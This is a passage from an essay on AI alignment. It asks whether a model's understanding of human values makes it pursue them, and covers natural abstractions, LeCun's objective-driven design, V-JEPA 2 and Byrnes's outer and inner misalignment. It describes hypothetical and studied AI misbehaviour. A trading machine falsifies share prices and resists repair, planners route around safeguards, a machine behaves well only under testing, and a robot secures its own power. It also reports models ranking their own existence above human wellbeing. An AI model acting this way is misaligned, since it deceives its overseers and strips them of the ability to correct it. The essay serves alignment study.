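The robot has the same common sense in all three rows. The forum participant is right that a good model prevents accidents caused by ignorance, but in the second row the robot knows what it is risking. Parents who watched it only while they were at home would think it was careful with babies.

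### Knowing, stating, predicting and acting

"Understanding a value" can refer to several different abilities. A fraudster who preys on trusting people could probably define honesty, and he is good at predicting who is honest, since honest people often expect honesty from others, but he doesn't act honestly himself. Many honest people would struggle to define the word. A machine could likewise learn a value well enough to predict people's reactions without being able to put it into words, or it could describe the value well without acting on it.

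In terms of the planner, let $v(s')$ be the model's estimate of how much people would value an outcome, and let $n(s')$ be the number of paperclips in it. An evaluator could combine the two:

$$U(s') = n(s') + w\,v(s')$$

More data and a larger network can make $v$ more accurate. But a more accurate $v$ doesn't change $w$, the weight that determines how much the machine cares, unless moral knowledge motivates by itself, as Kant thought.

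Knowing what one's designer intended need not change what one wants either. Byrnes retells a joke in which aliens announce that they bred humans as an experiment but mixed up the genes, so that people love their children when they were supposed to want to eat them. The aliens apologise and offer to rewire everyone. We would understand what the aliens had intended and still refuse the offer.

### The genie and the seed

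In 2013 Rob Bensinger of MIRI made the same point about a genie that knows what a wish was supposed to mean but doesn't care. He objected to the obvious remedy of programming the machine to do what people mean, because programmers have to write the goal into an early version of the machine, which he calls the seed. The seed is too simple to understand an instruction such as "be friendly". By the time the machine understands the phrase, it already has a goal, based on whatever its programmers knew when they wrote it.

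The designers of a seed AI can't avoid this problem by telling it to adopt good values once it is clever enough. They would have to give it criteria for recognising good values, and any mistake in the criteria would affect which values it adopted. The finished superintelligence could explain what they should have written, but they would have needed to know that before they built it.

Bensinger's objection is sound for a machine that becomes good at language only around the time it becomes dangerous. Researchers at MIRI more or less expected machines to develop this way. In 2010 Yudkowsky endorsed a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Language models then learned to understand English without gaining that kind of power, which reopened the possibility of explaining what people want to a fairly weak machine.

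### Barnett's claim about language models

Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He distinguished understanding values from specifying them. A system that understands values might lie about them or stay silent, so nobody else could use what it knows. Specifying values means producing a function that people can consult and that rates outcomes about as well as a person would. Barnett thought that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was already close to this, since it gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant. Engineers could ask a later model how good an outcome was and use the answer as $U(s')$.

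Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. He argued that MIRI had expected it to be difficult both to specify the function and to get a machine to maximise it. He cited a 2017 talk in which Soares used the film *Fantasia* as an example. Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room because his order left out everything else he cared about. Soares called this pretty realistic as fictional AI goes. Barnett did not expect language models to fail in this way.

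Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting people. He had stressed the complexity of human wishes because something complicated is harder to get into a machine's preferences than something simple. He compared progress in prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need good bearings but has a much bigger problem. Barnett complained, with some justification, that Yudkowsky was answering a claim Barnett had explicitly disowned.

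Soares addressed specification more directly. A language model can say what to do if a woman in labour needs to get to hospital and the car has a flat tyre, but Soares thought the hard part was to single out a goal that would still be good if a very powerful machine pursued it as far as it could. Barnett asked him to name a moral judgement that people could make but models would still be unable to make by 2028. Soares answered that ordinary people can't directly single out such a goal either, at least not in a form that anyone could hook up to a superintelligence.

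He did offer one test, which was to train a model only on text from before 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it proposes an indirect answer, such as working out what people would want after careful reflection. He didn't expect the next generation of models to pass, though he considered the test only loosely related to the ability that mattered.

A small calculation shows why Soares wanted a higher standard. Suppose a language model misjudges one outcome in 10,000. Someone who asks it for everyday advice will rarely notice. A planner that compares a million outcomes will encounter about 100 mistakes, and because it looks for the highest score, it will tend to choose outcomes the model has rated much too highly. An evaluator as good as a human judge may therefore be good enough for a household robot but not for a superintelligence.

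Another critic objected that "ring a random number and ask what's good" is also a very short specification of human values, and nobody thinks it solves anything. Barnett's defenders replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and doesn't know the situation, whereas a language model could be built into the machine and given all the information the planner has. This reply seems fair, but the language model helps only if the machine follows its answers.

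Barnett was probably right on the narrow historical question. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect machines to become so good at language so early. A year later Barnett restated his main point as a claim about conduct, that language models usually do what their users intend and don't push a literal reading of the instructions to an extreme. This behavior is more reassuring than a good score on an ethics test. But companies train their models specifically to follow instructions, so the behavior is evidence that training can make use of a model's understanding. It doesn't show that the understanding would have led to good conduct without that training.

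### Whether different minds form the same concepts

Engineers might also use a model's understanding of human values by finding the part of the model that represents them and connecting an evaluator to it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, considered how feasible this is in *Alignment By Default* (2020). A simulation of every molecule in a human body would predict everything the person did, so their values would be somewhere in the simulation, but nobody would know where to look. The same is true of trees in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet networks trained on images often have a simple representation of trees, such as the activity of one neuron or a pattern across several.

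Wentworth argues that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information that matters at a distance. The presence of a tree makes a difference to things far away, but the exact pattern of its bark does not. A network with limited capacity and a human brain will both tend to keep such summaries and drop the rest, so they should end up with similar concepts. He gave about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would have a simple representation of human values. He later said he had expressed this badly. He is confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but agnostic about whether "human values" is one.

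Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one learner's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable has to account for everything that the observations have in common. For Alice's variable $\Lambda$, this means that

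$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if either observation alone is enough to work hers out:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

Here $H$ measures how much uncertainty about $\Lambda$ remains. The standard example is temperature. Two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, so it can be worked out from either part. Once it is known, the molecules in one part give no further information about those in the other. Bob's variable must contain all the information the two parts share, which includes the temperature. If Alice's concept could not be worked out from $X_1$, the guarantee would fail, because Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his variable. Wentworth and Lorell show that if the conditions hold approximately, the guarantee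 does too.

Some human values may nearly meet these conditions. A mother's love for her children is probably evident from any month of her life. But no month reveals what she would want in a situation that nobody has faced, and a powerful machine could create many such situations. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, which is little help if the translation is too long or obscure to find.

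Researchers have looked for shared concepts in real networks too. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a common statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the evidence came from how researchers measured similarity. Wide networks can look alike by chance, and so can deep ones, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304.

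To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that, for example, captions no longer belonged to their pictures. They measured how similar the networks still appeared and counted only similarity above that level. Most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the networks still shared significantly more of each item's nearest neighbours than expected by chance. Among 1,001 items, for example, two unrelated networks would share on average 1% of each item's ten nearest neighbours. The distances between neighbours did not match across the networks.

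*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes the emphasis on close neighbours. Earlier comparisons of local and global similarity also varied in whether they measured which items are related or how far apart they are, so the difference in results might have nothing to do with locality.

Either way, separately trained networks share some structure, which supports Wentworth's general idea. But the fact that they all represent a dog as similar to a wolf does not show that they would share a concept of harm, and an evaluator would need a concept of harm that applied correctly in unusual cases as well as typical ones.

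Yudkowsky doubts that values will translate well. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that this is the main source of their disagreement, and says that if natural abstraction failed completely, a 99% chance of doom would seem reasonable to him. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 10–20%. Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to find a recognisable concept of an electron inside an AI. He expects bigger differences for concepts that depend on how the mind using them works. Whether something is "easy to understand", for instance, depends on how much effort it takes, and a machine might have nothing that corresponds to effort. He calls human values "heavily reflective concepts" of this kind.

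One reader answered that a machine would need these concepts anyway to predict people, much as knowing the right answer helps in guessing what mistakes students will make. This is convincing for values that show up in everyday behaviour, but less so for what people would want after long reflection, because a model has much less behaviour to learn that from.

### Aiming at one concept among many

Even if a network contains a good concept of human values, training still has to make that concept the goal. *Alignment By Default* describes how this might happen without special effort. People rate a system's behaviour, and their ratings are an imperfect guide to what they value. If the system already has a simple concept of human values, using it might be the easiest way to get good ratings. For this to work, the ratings must be accurate enough to pick out the right concept but too noisy for the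 system to learn how the raters decide. Wentworth admits that there may be no level of accuracy that meets both conditions. He gave this route a 10–20% chance of success if the concept is there, and multiplying by his 70% estimate that it is there gives 7–14% overall.

He thought the most likely failure was a system that looks as though it is doing what people want. A reader of the essay argued that a model that predicts people well will also contain a concept of what people say they value, and probably several, for different groups. Since the ratings come from what people say, one of these concepts may fit the ratings better than the concept of what people actually value.

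A participant in the debate over Barnett's essay pointed out that a better model doesn't necessarily help, because it makes the wrong concepts easier to aim at too. Let $K(G \mid M)$ be the number of bits needed to pick out a goal $G$, given a world model $M$. If two goals do equally well in training, and training favours simpler goals in proportion to $2^{-K}$, then

$$\frac{P(\text{welfare})}{P(\text{approval})} = 2^{K(\text{approval} \mid M) - K(\text{welfare} \mid M)}$$

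Suppose it takes 25 bits to specify human welfare and 20 to specify human approval, and each extra bit halves the chance that training produces that goal. Training is then 32 times as likely to produce a machine that seeks approval as one that seeks welfare. If a better model reduces the figures to 15 and 10 bits, welfare becomes much easier to specify, but the odds are still 32 to 1 against it. Real training doesn't follow such a neat rule, and for all anyone knows the gap might favour welfare. But the calculation shows that Barnett could be right that human values have become easier to specify, while the odds of getting the right goal stay the same.

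Yudkowsky suspected that he and Wentworth disagreed mostly about whether machine learning can aim a system at any chosen concept. Wentworth answered that he didn't expect ordinary training to do this reliably either. He put more hope in learning to read a network's concepts well enough to connect its planning to the right one by hand.

### Preferences and conduct in trained models

Language models have no separate evaluator to inspect, so researchers have to infer the models' preferences from their behaviour. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They also swapped the order of the options, in case a model favoured whichever came first.

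They then tested whether a single scale of value could account for each model's answers. Each outcome $x$ gets an average value $m_x$ and a variance $s_x^2$, which allows for inconsistent answers. The scheme measures the gap between two outcomes in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}}$$

The chance that the model picks $x$ over $y$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If $x$ is worth one unit more than $y$ on average and both variances are 0.5, then $z$ is 1 and the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

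The larger models gave more decisive answers and fitted this scheme better. They also had fewer circular preferences, which a trader could exploit. Choosing between each pair of three outcomes by coin toss would produce a circle a quarter of the time, while the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. Some of the values they report are alarming, including cases in which a model valued its own existence above human well-being.

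Nobody wrote these rankings into the models, which challenges the view that a learned model stays neutral until engineers attach an evaluator. But the experiment measured stated preferences, and a system that predicts text well can also answer as a consistent character would. A novelist could fill in the same questionnaire for a murderer without wanting to kill anyone. To show that the rankings work as an evaluator, researchers would need to see them guide a model's actions when it has real choices.

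The results also give little support to the idea that understanding leads to good values. The models became more coherent as they became more capable, but a coherent ranking can put a machine's survival above human welfare. Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model so that its preferences moved towards those of a citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new scenarios. They therefore changed its values after it had learned about the world, as one would expect if knowledge and values are at least partly separable.

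Experiments on fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, suggest that the separation is not clean. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow task makes it behave badly on a broad range of other questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why this effect is uneven. They varied the learning schedule but found no strong example of a model that did equally well on the narrow task and behaved better elsewhere. A model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The researchers also found moderate to high overlap between the shifts that fine-tuning caused in this activity on the training examples and on the unrelated questions.

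A model that starts giving harmful answers after a little extra training has presumably not forgotten what harm is. Emergent misalignment is therefore a clear case of a model's conduct changing while its understanding stays much the same. However, the harmful answers spread to other questions, which suggests that engineers can't adjust one piece of a model's conduct on its own, as they might adjust one number in an evaluator. How far a change spreads depends on what the model had already learned, so its knowledge helps determine its values in practice, even if it doesn't determine whether they are good.

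Good conduct might spread in the same way. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of human text, probably gives it human-like concepts of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness very early in development. A model can have these concepts without being motivated by them, but later training can refer to them, which was not possible with Bensinger's seed because it was too simple.

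When Anthropic trains its Claude models, it relies on their ability to understand values. In January 2026 it replaced a list of separate principles with a new constitution for use in training, which mainly explains why Claude should act in certain ways. This approach works only if Claude can follow the reasons and apply them to cases that nobody listed. But Anthropic doesn't assume that Claude will hold the values it understands. The constitution keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases, and when aims conflict it generally puts accepting appropriate human oversight ahead of Claude's own ethical judgement, because training may have left the model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values.

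## How a world model is given goals, and how that can go wrong

Anthropic trains knowledge and values into the same network. Hawkins would instead have engineers build a world model without goals, then connect it to separate goals and safeguards. But his theory of the neocortex offers little guidance on how to write those goals. Other researchers have tried to design the goal component, and some think most of the danger lies in it.

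### LeCun's cost module

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, set out one of the best-known designs in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Its planner, called the actor, proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module gives each state a number that measures the machine's "discomfort". The actor looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost, carries out the first action, and plans again from the new situation. Another module, the configurator, adjusts the others to suit the task.

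The cost of a state $s$ has two parts:

$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)$$

The intrinsic cost, $IC$, measures how bad the current state is in itself. Engineers write it, and training doesn't change it. The trainable critic, $TC$, predicts future intrinsic cost. It learns to do this from a memory of past states and what followed them. Suppose a robot is far from its charger with a half-empty battery. Nothing is wrong yet, so the intrinsic cost is low, but the critic will predict a high cost if similar situations have ended in a flat battery.

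All the machine's basic drives belong in the intrinsic cost. LeCun suggests that a legged robot could find it pleasant to stand up, and that robots could enjoy new situations, human company and the sight of happy people. They would find extreme heat and low energy reserves unpleasant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds violations of "hard-coded behavioral constraints" to the unpleasant things. LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside interference should be able to change the intrinsic cost, because the machine might then drift into bad behaviour. However, he also lets the configurator adjust it so that the machine behaves differently at different times. If the configurator learns, a learned part of the machine will influence how much each fixed drive counts.

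LeCun and Hawkins both put the drives outside the world model. Hawkins wants to leave emotion out, but LeCun expects machines built this way to have the equivalent of emotions, since a critic that predicts pain does roughly what fear does in an animal.

LeCun has since put more emphasis on guardrails, which limit what the machine may do while it pursues its objective. He expects them to make future systems "safe by construction", according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. One way to write this is

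$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(\hat{s}_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_j(\hat{s}_t) \le 0 \text{ for every rule } j$$

where $\hat{s}_t$ is the state that the model predicts at step $t$, and $g_j$ is positive if that state would break rule $j$. Engineers could also treat a broken rule as just another cost, but then a large enough benefit would outweigh it. If breaking a rule costs 40 units and saves 50, the machine will break it. With a strict limit, no saving is large enough. But even a strict limit applies only to what the model predicts, and only as well as $g_j$ expresses what the engineers meant.

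### A robot arm with a picture of its goal

A practical reason to learn the model separately from the goal is that rewards carry very little information. In slides for a colloquium, LeCun (2022) estimated that a reward provides a few bits for some samples, while predicting the future frames of a video provides millions of bits per sample.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, put this into practice at Meta in *V-JEPA 2*. They hid parts of clips from more than a million hours of internet video and trained a network to predict a compressed description of the missing parts. They then froze that network and trained a second one on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm to predict how the description would change after a given movement. The robot clips included failures as well as successes, and the researchers used no labels to distinguish them.

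At this point the system has a world model and no goal. To give it one, a person supplies a photograph of the result they want. Let $z$ be the network's description of what the camera sees now, $s$ the position of the arm, and $z_g$ the description of the photograph. The planner looks for the movements $a_{1:T}$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

where $P$ is the description that the model predicts after those movements. The double bars add up the differences between the two descriptions. This one line is the whole evaluator, with no intrinsic cost and no critic.

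To choose a movement, the planner tries 800 random candidates, keeps the best, and samples new ones around them. It does this ten times, which takes about 16 seconds, then moves the arm and starts again. Assran and colleagues tested the planner in two laboratories absent from the training data and compared it with Octo, which learns by imitating demonstrations. Each figure is the average success rate over ten trials in each laboratory.

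| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

This is good evidence for Hawkins's picture. The model learned without any reward, and a new photograph changes the arm's goal without changing the model. The researchers also ran the same kind of search with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Given the same goal, V-JEPA 2, the better model, was more likely to reach it. In the same laboratory, it picked up and placed the cup 80% of the time and the box 50% of the time, while Cosmos needed four minutes per movement and never completed the task.

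But the arm is a very weak planner. For the pick-and-place tasks, people gave the system three photographs to use as goals: the hand gripping the object, the object near its destination, and the finished result. The system worked towards the first for four steps, the second for ten and the last for four. People therefore did most of the long-range planning. Assran and colleagues explain that planning further ahead is hard because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

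A photograph is also a rather strange goal. The score counts everything in view, including things nobody cares about, and leaves out everything else. If a glass stood just outside the picture, knocking it over would not change the score. The movement with the best score can also be wrong. In one test, the correct movement was twice as long. The arm still reaches its target in such cases because it looks again after each movement and corrects itself, but that works only for mistakes it can undo.

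### Byrnes's Judge and the Mars colony

Byrnes considers how engineers could give the machine Hawkins describes a goal such as "build a colony that people can live in, and harm no one on the way". Such a goal can't be photographed the way a cup on a table can. He turns Hawkins's story of the hungry animal and the tigers into a design with two main parts, a learned model that proposes plans and a Judge that scores them. Then he asks what code the Judge should contain to make a robot build the infrastructure for a colony on Mars.

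Byrnes assumes that the Judge is a fairly simple program written by people. He argues that if it were an intelligent system that understood the world, it would need motives of its own, and the engineers would have to solve the same problem again. So the Judge must score plans without understanding them.

Suppose the colony needs an oxygen machine, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant, which has run out. The robot has to think of ways to get some, and the Judge has to favour the promising ones, although nothing in its code refers to lubricants.

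Byrnes's solution is for value to spread backwards from the goal. When the model produces a plan in which an oxygen machine helps to establish the colony, the Judge stores a positive value for the pattern of activity that stands for "oxygen machine". Later, a plan in which a gear completes the machine gives value to the gear, and the same happens with the lubricant. A simple rule of this kind is

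$$V(x) \leftarrow V(x) + \alpha\,[\,p\,V(y) - V(x)\,]$$

where $x$ is a means to $y$, $p$ is how much $x$ raises the chance of getting $y$ according to the model, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly stored values change. Say the colony is worth 100. If the oxygen machine raises the chance of a colony by 60 percentage points, its value will settle at 60. If the gear raises the chance of a working machine by 50 points, it will settle at 30, and a lubricant that raises the chance of a working gear by 80 points will settle at 24. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the lubricant's value rises from 0 to 12, then 18, then 21, as the robot keeps returning to the plan.

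Byrnes thinks the human brain has a mechanism like this, partly in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Such a mechanism would let a machine pursue many things its designers never listed, such as the nail clipper in Hawkins's example. But it doesn't explain how the colony first gets its value of 100. A simple program can't recognise a good colony, and Byrnes says he doesn't know how to solve this problem.

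One of Byrnes's readers objected that the Judge need not be so simple. It could be a large neural network trained to recognise good plans, since recognising patterns doesn't require motives. Byrnes replied that he was open to this and had kept the Judge simple to make the problem clear. The objection seems right, and Hawkins's premise supports it, since a model without goals could presumably be part of a Judge without adding any. But someone would still have to train the network. Byrnes wondered whether people would show it 5,000 examples of a machine that accepts correction and 5,000 of one that doesn't, and he did not know whether that would work.

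### Outer and inner misalignment

The design can go wrong in two ways. The Judge's evaluations may not match what its designers want, which is called outer misalignment. The values the system learns and stores may also differ from what the Judge rewards, which is called inner misalignment.

Byrnes illustrates outer misalignment with a machine that runs a company. Its designers fear a shareholder lawsuit, so they reluctantly set the Judge to score only the share price, with higher as good and lower as bad. The machine makes sensible business decisions for a year or two, but it keeps learning and eventually finds a way to tamper with the stock exchange's computers so that they show an enormous price. It also tries to stop anyone from fixing them.

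The scores below are invented, but they show how the two problems differ.

| Plan | Value to the owners | Judge's score | Stored value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch a better product | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Falsify the share price | −100 | +100 | 0 |
| Hold another press conference | 0 | 0 | +5 |

Falsifying the price is outer misalignment, because the Judge rewards something the owners would hate. The press conference is an example of inner misalignment, because the machine has stored a positive value for press conferences after earlier ones raised the price, even though another would achieve nothing. Stored values can also be incomplete. If the Judge penalizes lying but no experience has ever triggered that penalty, the stored values don't discourage lying.

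The stored value of falsifying the price is zero because the machine has never evaluated that action. For a while, this protects the owners from the mistake in the Judge. Once the model can predict the results of tampering, the stored value will rise towards 100. Better learning can thus make the machine more dangerous even as it reduces inner misalignment. Good behaviour in the early years is therefore weak evidence that the Judge is right.

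Byrnes uses Hawkins himself as an example of inner misalignment. *A Thousand Brains* describes how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, and Hawkins wants it to. Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins can plan to defeat his own motivational system and yet see little risk in giving machines a similar one.

This is a good point, but the example is less clear than it looks. Byrnes thinks that someone who refuses sweets may like the thought of eating them but dislike the thought of being a person who eats them, and that this dislike comes from social instincts in the brainstem. On this account, one innate drive outweighs another with the help of a learned idea about oneself, rather than the neocortex overriding the old brain with motives of its own. That should still worry Hawkins, because a designer who gave a machine a few simple drives would have trouble predicting which would outweigh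 the others once the machine had formed such ideas.

Engineers might not have to solve the two problems separately. Byrnes notes that if they could read a trained critic well enough, they could directly compare what the machine had learned to pursue with what they wanted, even if the evaluator was imperfect.

### Active inference and MuZero

In LeCun's and Byrnes's designs, an engineer can identify which part is the world model and which part supplies the goals. Some other designs mix the two, so the comparison with a map fits them less well.

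Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed to explain how brains work, has no separate reward. An agent's preferences are predictions about what it will sense. In this theory, a person's body predicts a temperature of about 37°C, and the person makes that prediction come true by putting on a coat or going indoors.

Let $\tilde{P}(o)$ be the probability that the agent's preferences give to an observation $o$, and let $Q(o \mid \pi)$ be the probability of observing $o$ if the agent follows plan $\pi$. Leaving out a term that favours plans that reduce uncertainty, the agent picks the plan with the highest value of

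$$\sum_o Q(o \mid \pi)\, \ln \tilde{P}(o)$$

Suppose the preferences give "warm" a probability of 0.9 and "cold" a probability of 0.1. Staying out in the snow has an 80% chance of leaving the agent cold, so that plan scores about −1.86. Going indoors has a 10% chance of leaving it cold and scores about −0.33, so the agent goes indoors.

The formula has the same form as the planner's, with $Q$ as the world model and $\ln \tilde{P}$ as the evaluator. The world model should change with evidence, but the preference has to resist it. If the agent treated its preferred temperature as an ordinary prediction, a night in the snow would teach it to expect to be cold, and it would stop looking for shelter. So active inference expresses both goals and beliefs as probabilities, but it still needs something that acts as a goal.

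MuZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2019, is a harder case for Hawkins. It learned to play chess, Go, shogi and many Atari video games without a built-in simulator of their rules. Like V-JEPA 2, it plans by predicting what its actions would lead to, but it learns its model in a very different way. From its current internal description $h$ and an action $a$, it predicts a reward $r$ and a new description $h'$. From $h'$ it predicts how well the game will go, $v$, and which moves are promising, $m$:

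$$(r, h') = g(h, a), \qquad (v, m) = f(h')$$

Training corrects the predictions of $r$, $v$ and $m$, but nothing requires $h'$ to match the next image on the screen, so the model can leave out whatever makes no difference to the score. For example, if clouds drifted across the background of a game, MuZero could play it perfectly with no information about them. If the programmers then changed the rules to reward hitting the clouds, MuZero would have to learn that part of the game from the beginning.

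MuZero's model is therefore specialised for the goal it was trained on. An engineer couldn't simply attach a new evaluator, as someone can give V-JEPA 2 a new goal photograph. V-JEPA 2 also leaves things out, because its training favours what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object, over details such as the position of every leaf on a tree. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant. A user with an unusual goal might need some of the details that V-JEPA 2 leaves out.

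MuZero does support Hawkins on another point, that goals have to come from outside the learning process. Byrnes remarks in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that if programmers set MuZero's reward to zero in every situation, it will produce random outputs forever and won't develop a goal of its own, such as fighting for justice. But without a reward it won't learn a useful model either, so engineers couldn't remove MuZero's goal and keep a neutral map.

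The more varied the goals a system has to pursue, the less its model can leave out. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent can achieve a wide range of goals over many steps, its behaviour must contain an accurate model of its environment. So the map analogy probably fits a general-purpose machine better than one that only plays games.

Even in LeCun's design, the names of the modules may be misleading. Byrnes (2023) criticised the design in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, and remarked in the comments that it helps to know where each part is stored, what its job is and how training updates it. A reader objected that the actor and the critic would each learn a good deal about the world, and that values and plans could leak into the world model. Byrnes replied that he preferred to keep the usual names, and that the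 failure he had in mind happens when every part does its normal job. The reader added that the critic might mispredict the intrinsic cost, and that the actor might learn to minimise something other than the critic's estimate. Engineers who rely on the modules being separate would therefore have to check that they remain so after training.

### Safeguards that a planner can foresee

Safeguards make sense if a machine might have the wrong goal, and Hawkins compares them to the automatic brakes in his car. But as Byrnes pointed out, those brakes never have to stop a car that is trying to crash.

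A planner whose model includes the safeguard will take it into account like anything else that affects the outcome. Let $q(a)$ be the probability that the safeguard stops plan $a$. If the plan would otherwise succeed, its expected score is

$$(1 - q(a))\,U_{\text{success}} + q(a)\,U_{\text{blocked}}$$

As long as success scores higher, the planner has an incentive to keep $q(a)$ low. It can do this with a harmless plan or with a harmful one that the safeguard doesn't recognise, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

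Suppose a warehouse robot stops whenever its camera detects a person within two metres, and someone is working in an aisle. The robot could wait for them to leave or take a faster route behind shelves that hide them from the camera. Neither plan triggers the safeguard. If the evaluator counts only time, the robot takes the faster route, although nobody gave it the goal of defeating the safeguard and it has no hostility towards the worker.

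Searching through many plans also exposes rare gaps in a safeguard, just as it exposes rare mistakes in an evaluator. If a safeguard misses a fraction $f$ of harmful plans, and a planner considers $n$ of them with independent chances of being missed, the probability that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If a safeguard misses one harmful plan in 1,000, a planner that considers 1,000 harmful plans has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the safeguard misses. At 5,000 harmful plans, the chance is over 99%. The planner will choose a missed plan only if it scores better than every safe plan, which depends on the planner's goals.

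Byrnes adds that a machine whose goals favoured the safeguard would even repair it if it broke. The alternative is a barrier so strong that no plan can get past it. Marcus Hutter and colleagues described such a barrier, with nested sealed rooms, laser interlocks and shielding against radio signals. Byrnes thinks something like that could work, but it has little in common with a car's brakes.

LeCun's guardrails have an advantage here because they are part of the planning problem. In the warehouse, a guardrail could require two metres between the robot and the nearest person in every state the model predicts. The model includes the worker behind the shelves, so the faster route would break this rule even though the camera couldn't see anyone. The planner would then use its full ability to find a route that followed it.

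This improves on a separate emergency stop, but it depends on finding people and distances reliably in the model's internal description of the world. Rules can be easy to write and check when they concern something engineers can measure directly. V-JEPA 2's planner, for example, considers only movements of up to about 13 cm, because the model's predictions are less reliable for larger ones. Nobody knows how to write "don't manipulate anyone" with the same precision.

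### Aircraft, guardrails and the order of work

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to continue this work at a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). He aims to build systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and "plan complex action sequences" (Fortune, 2025). By March 2026 AMI had raised $1.03 billion (Bloomberg, *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026). In a statement reposted by Conffab, AMI describes systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails".

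French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* reports that LeCun considers language models intrinsically unsafe and presents this design as safer. According to Stellar Moments' summary of an interview, his reason is that training covers only a tiny share of the prompts people could write, so nobody can guarantee how a language model will respond to the rest. An objective-driven system would apply its guardrails every time it acted.

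But the learned parts of LeCun's own design have the same weakness. A world model also trains on a tiny share of possible situations. LeCun can guarantee that the machine will check predicted states against its rules, but it can still break those rules if the model fails to predict a harm. V-JEPA 2 makes errors when the robot's base is out of the camera's view, and the researchers had to try several camera positions before they found one that worked well.

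His broader reply is that engineers can solve such problems step by step. Digital Watch reports that he compares the risk to that of flying, which careful engineering and regulation have made low. Engineers didn't prove in advance that airliners would be safe, but built simple aircraft, studied the failures and improved the designs. The first objective-driven machines, such as a robot arm that needs 16 seconds to plan a short movement, will also be weak, and people will be able to stop and correct them.

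The comparison with aircraft is fair for machines at that level, but an aircraft can't predict an inspection and change what it does to pass. If a capable machine could predict that its engineers would shut it down for a certain action, it might avoid that action during tests and take it later. Step-by-step engineering works only if people can see failures while they can still correct them. LeCun's argument is strongest if abilities grow slowly and every serious fault shows up early.

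Byrnes argues that some of the drives LeCun suggests for the intrinsic cost could bring a machine into conflict with its owners. A robot that dislikes having a low battery and predicts that people may not recharge it has a reason to secure its own power supply. Byrnes thinks removing the drive for energy wouldn't be enough, because many useful goals would create similar incentives and a machine may need curiosity to learn.

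The drives meant to make the machine kind could fail in a different way, by rewarding it for harming people. LeCun mentions these drives only briefly, so Byrnes describes one way they might be built. People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it, and put it in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes then imagines a machine that straps people to beds and gives them a constant supply of heroin. They are happy, feel no pain, and thank the machine for continuing, so the network might give the machine excellent scores.

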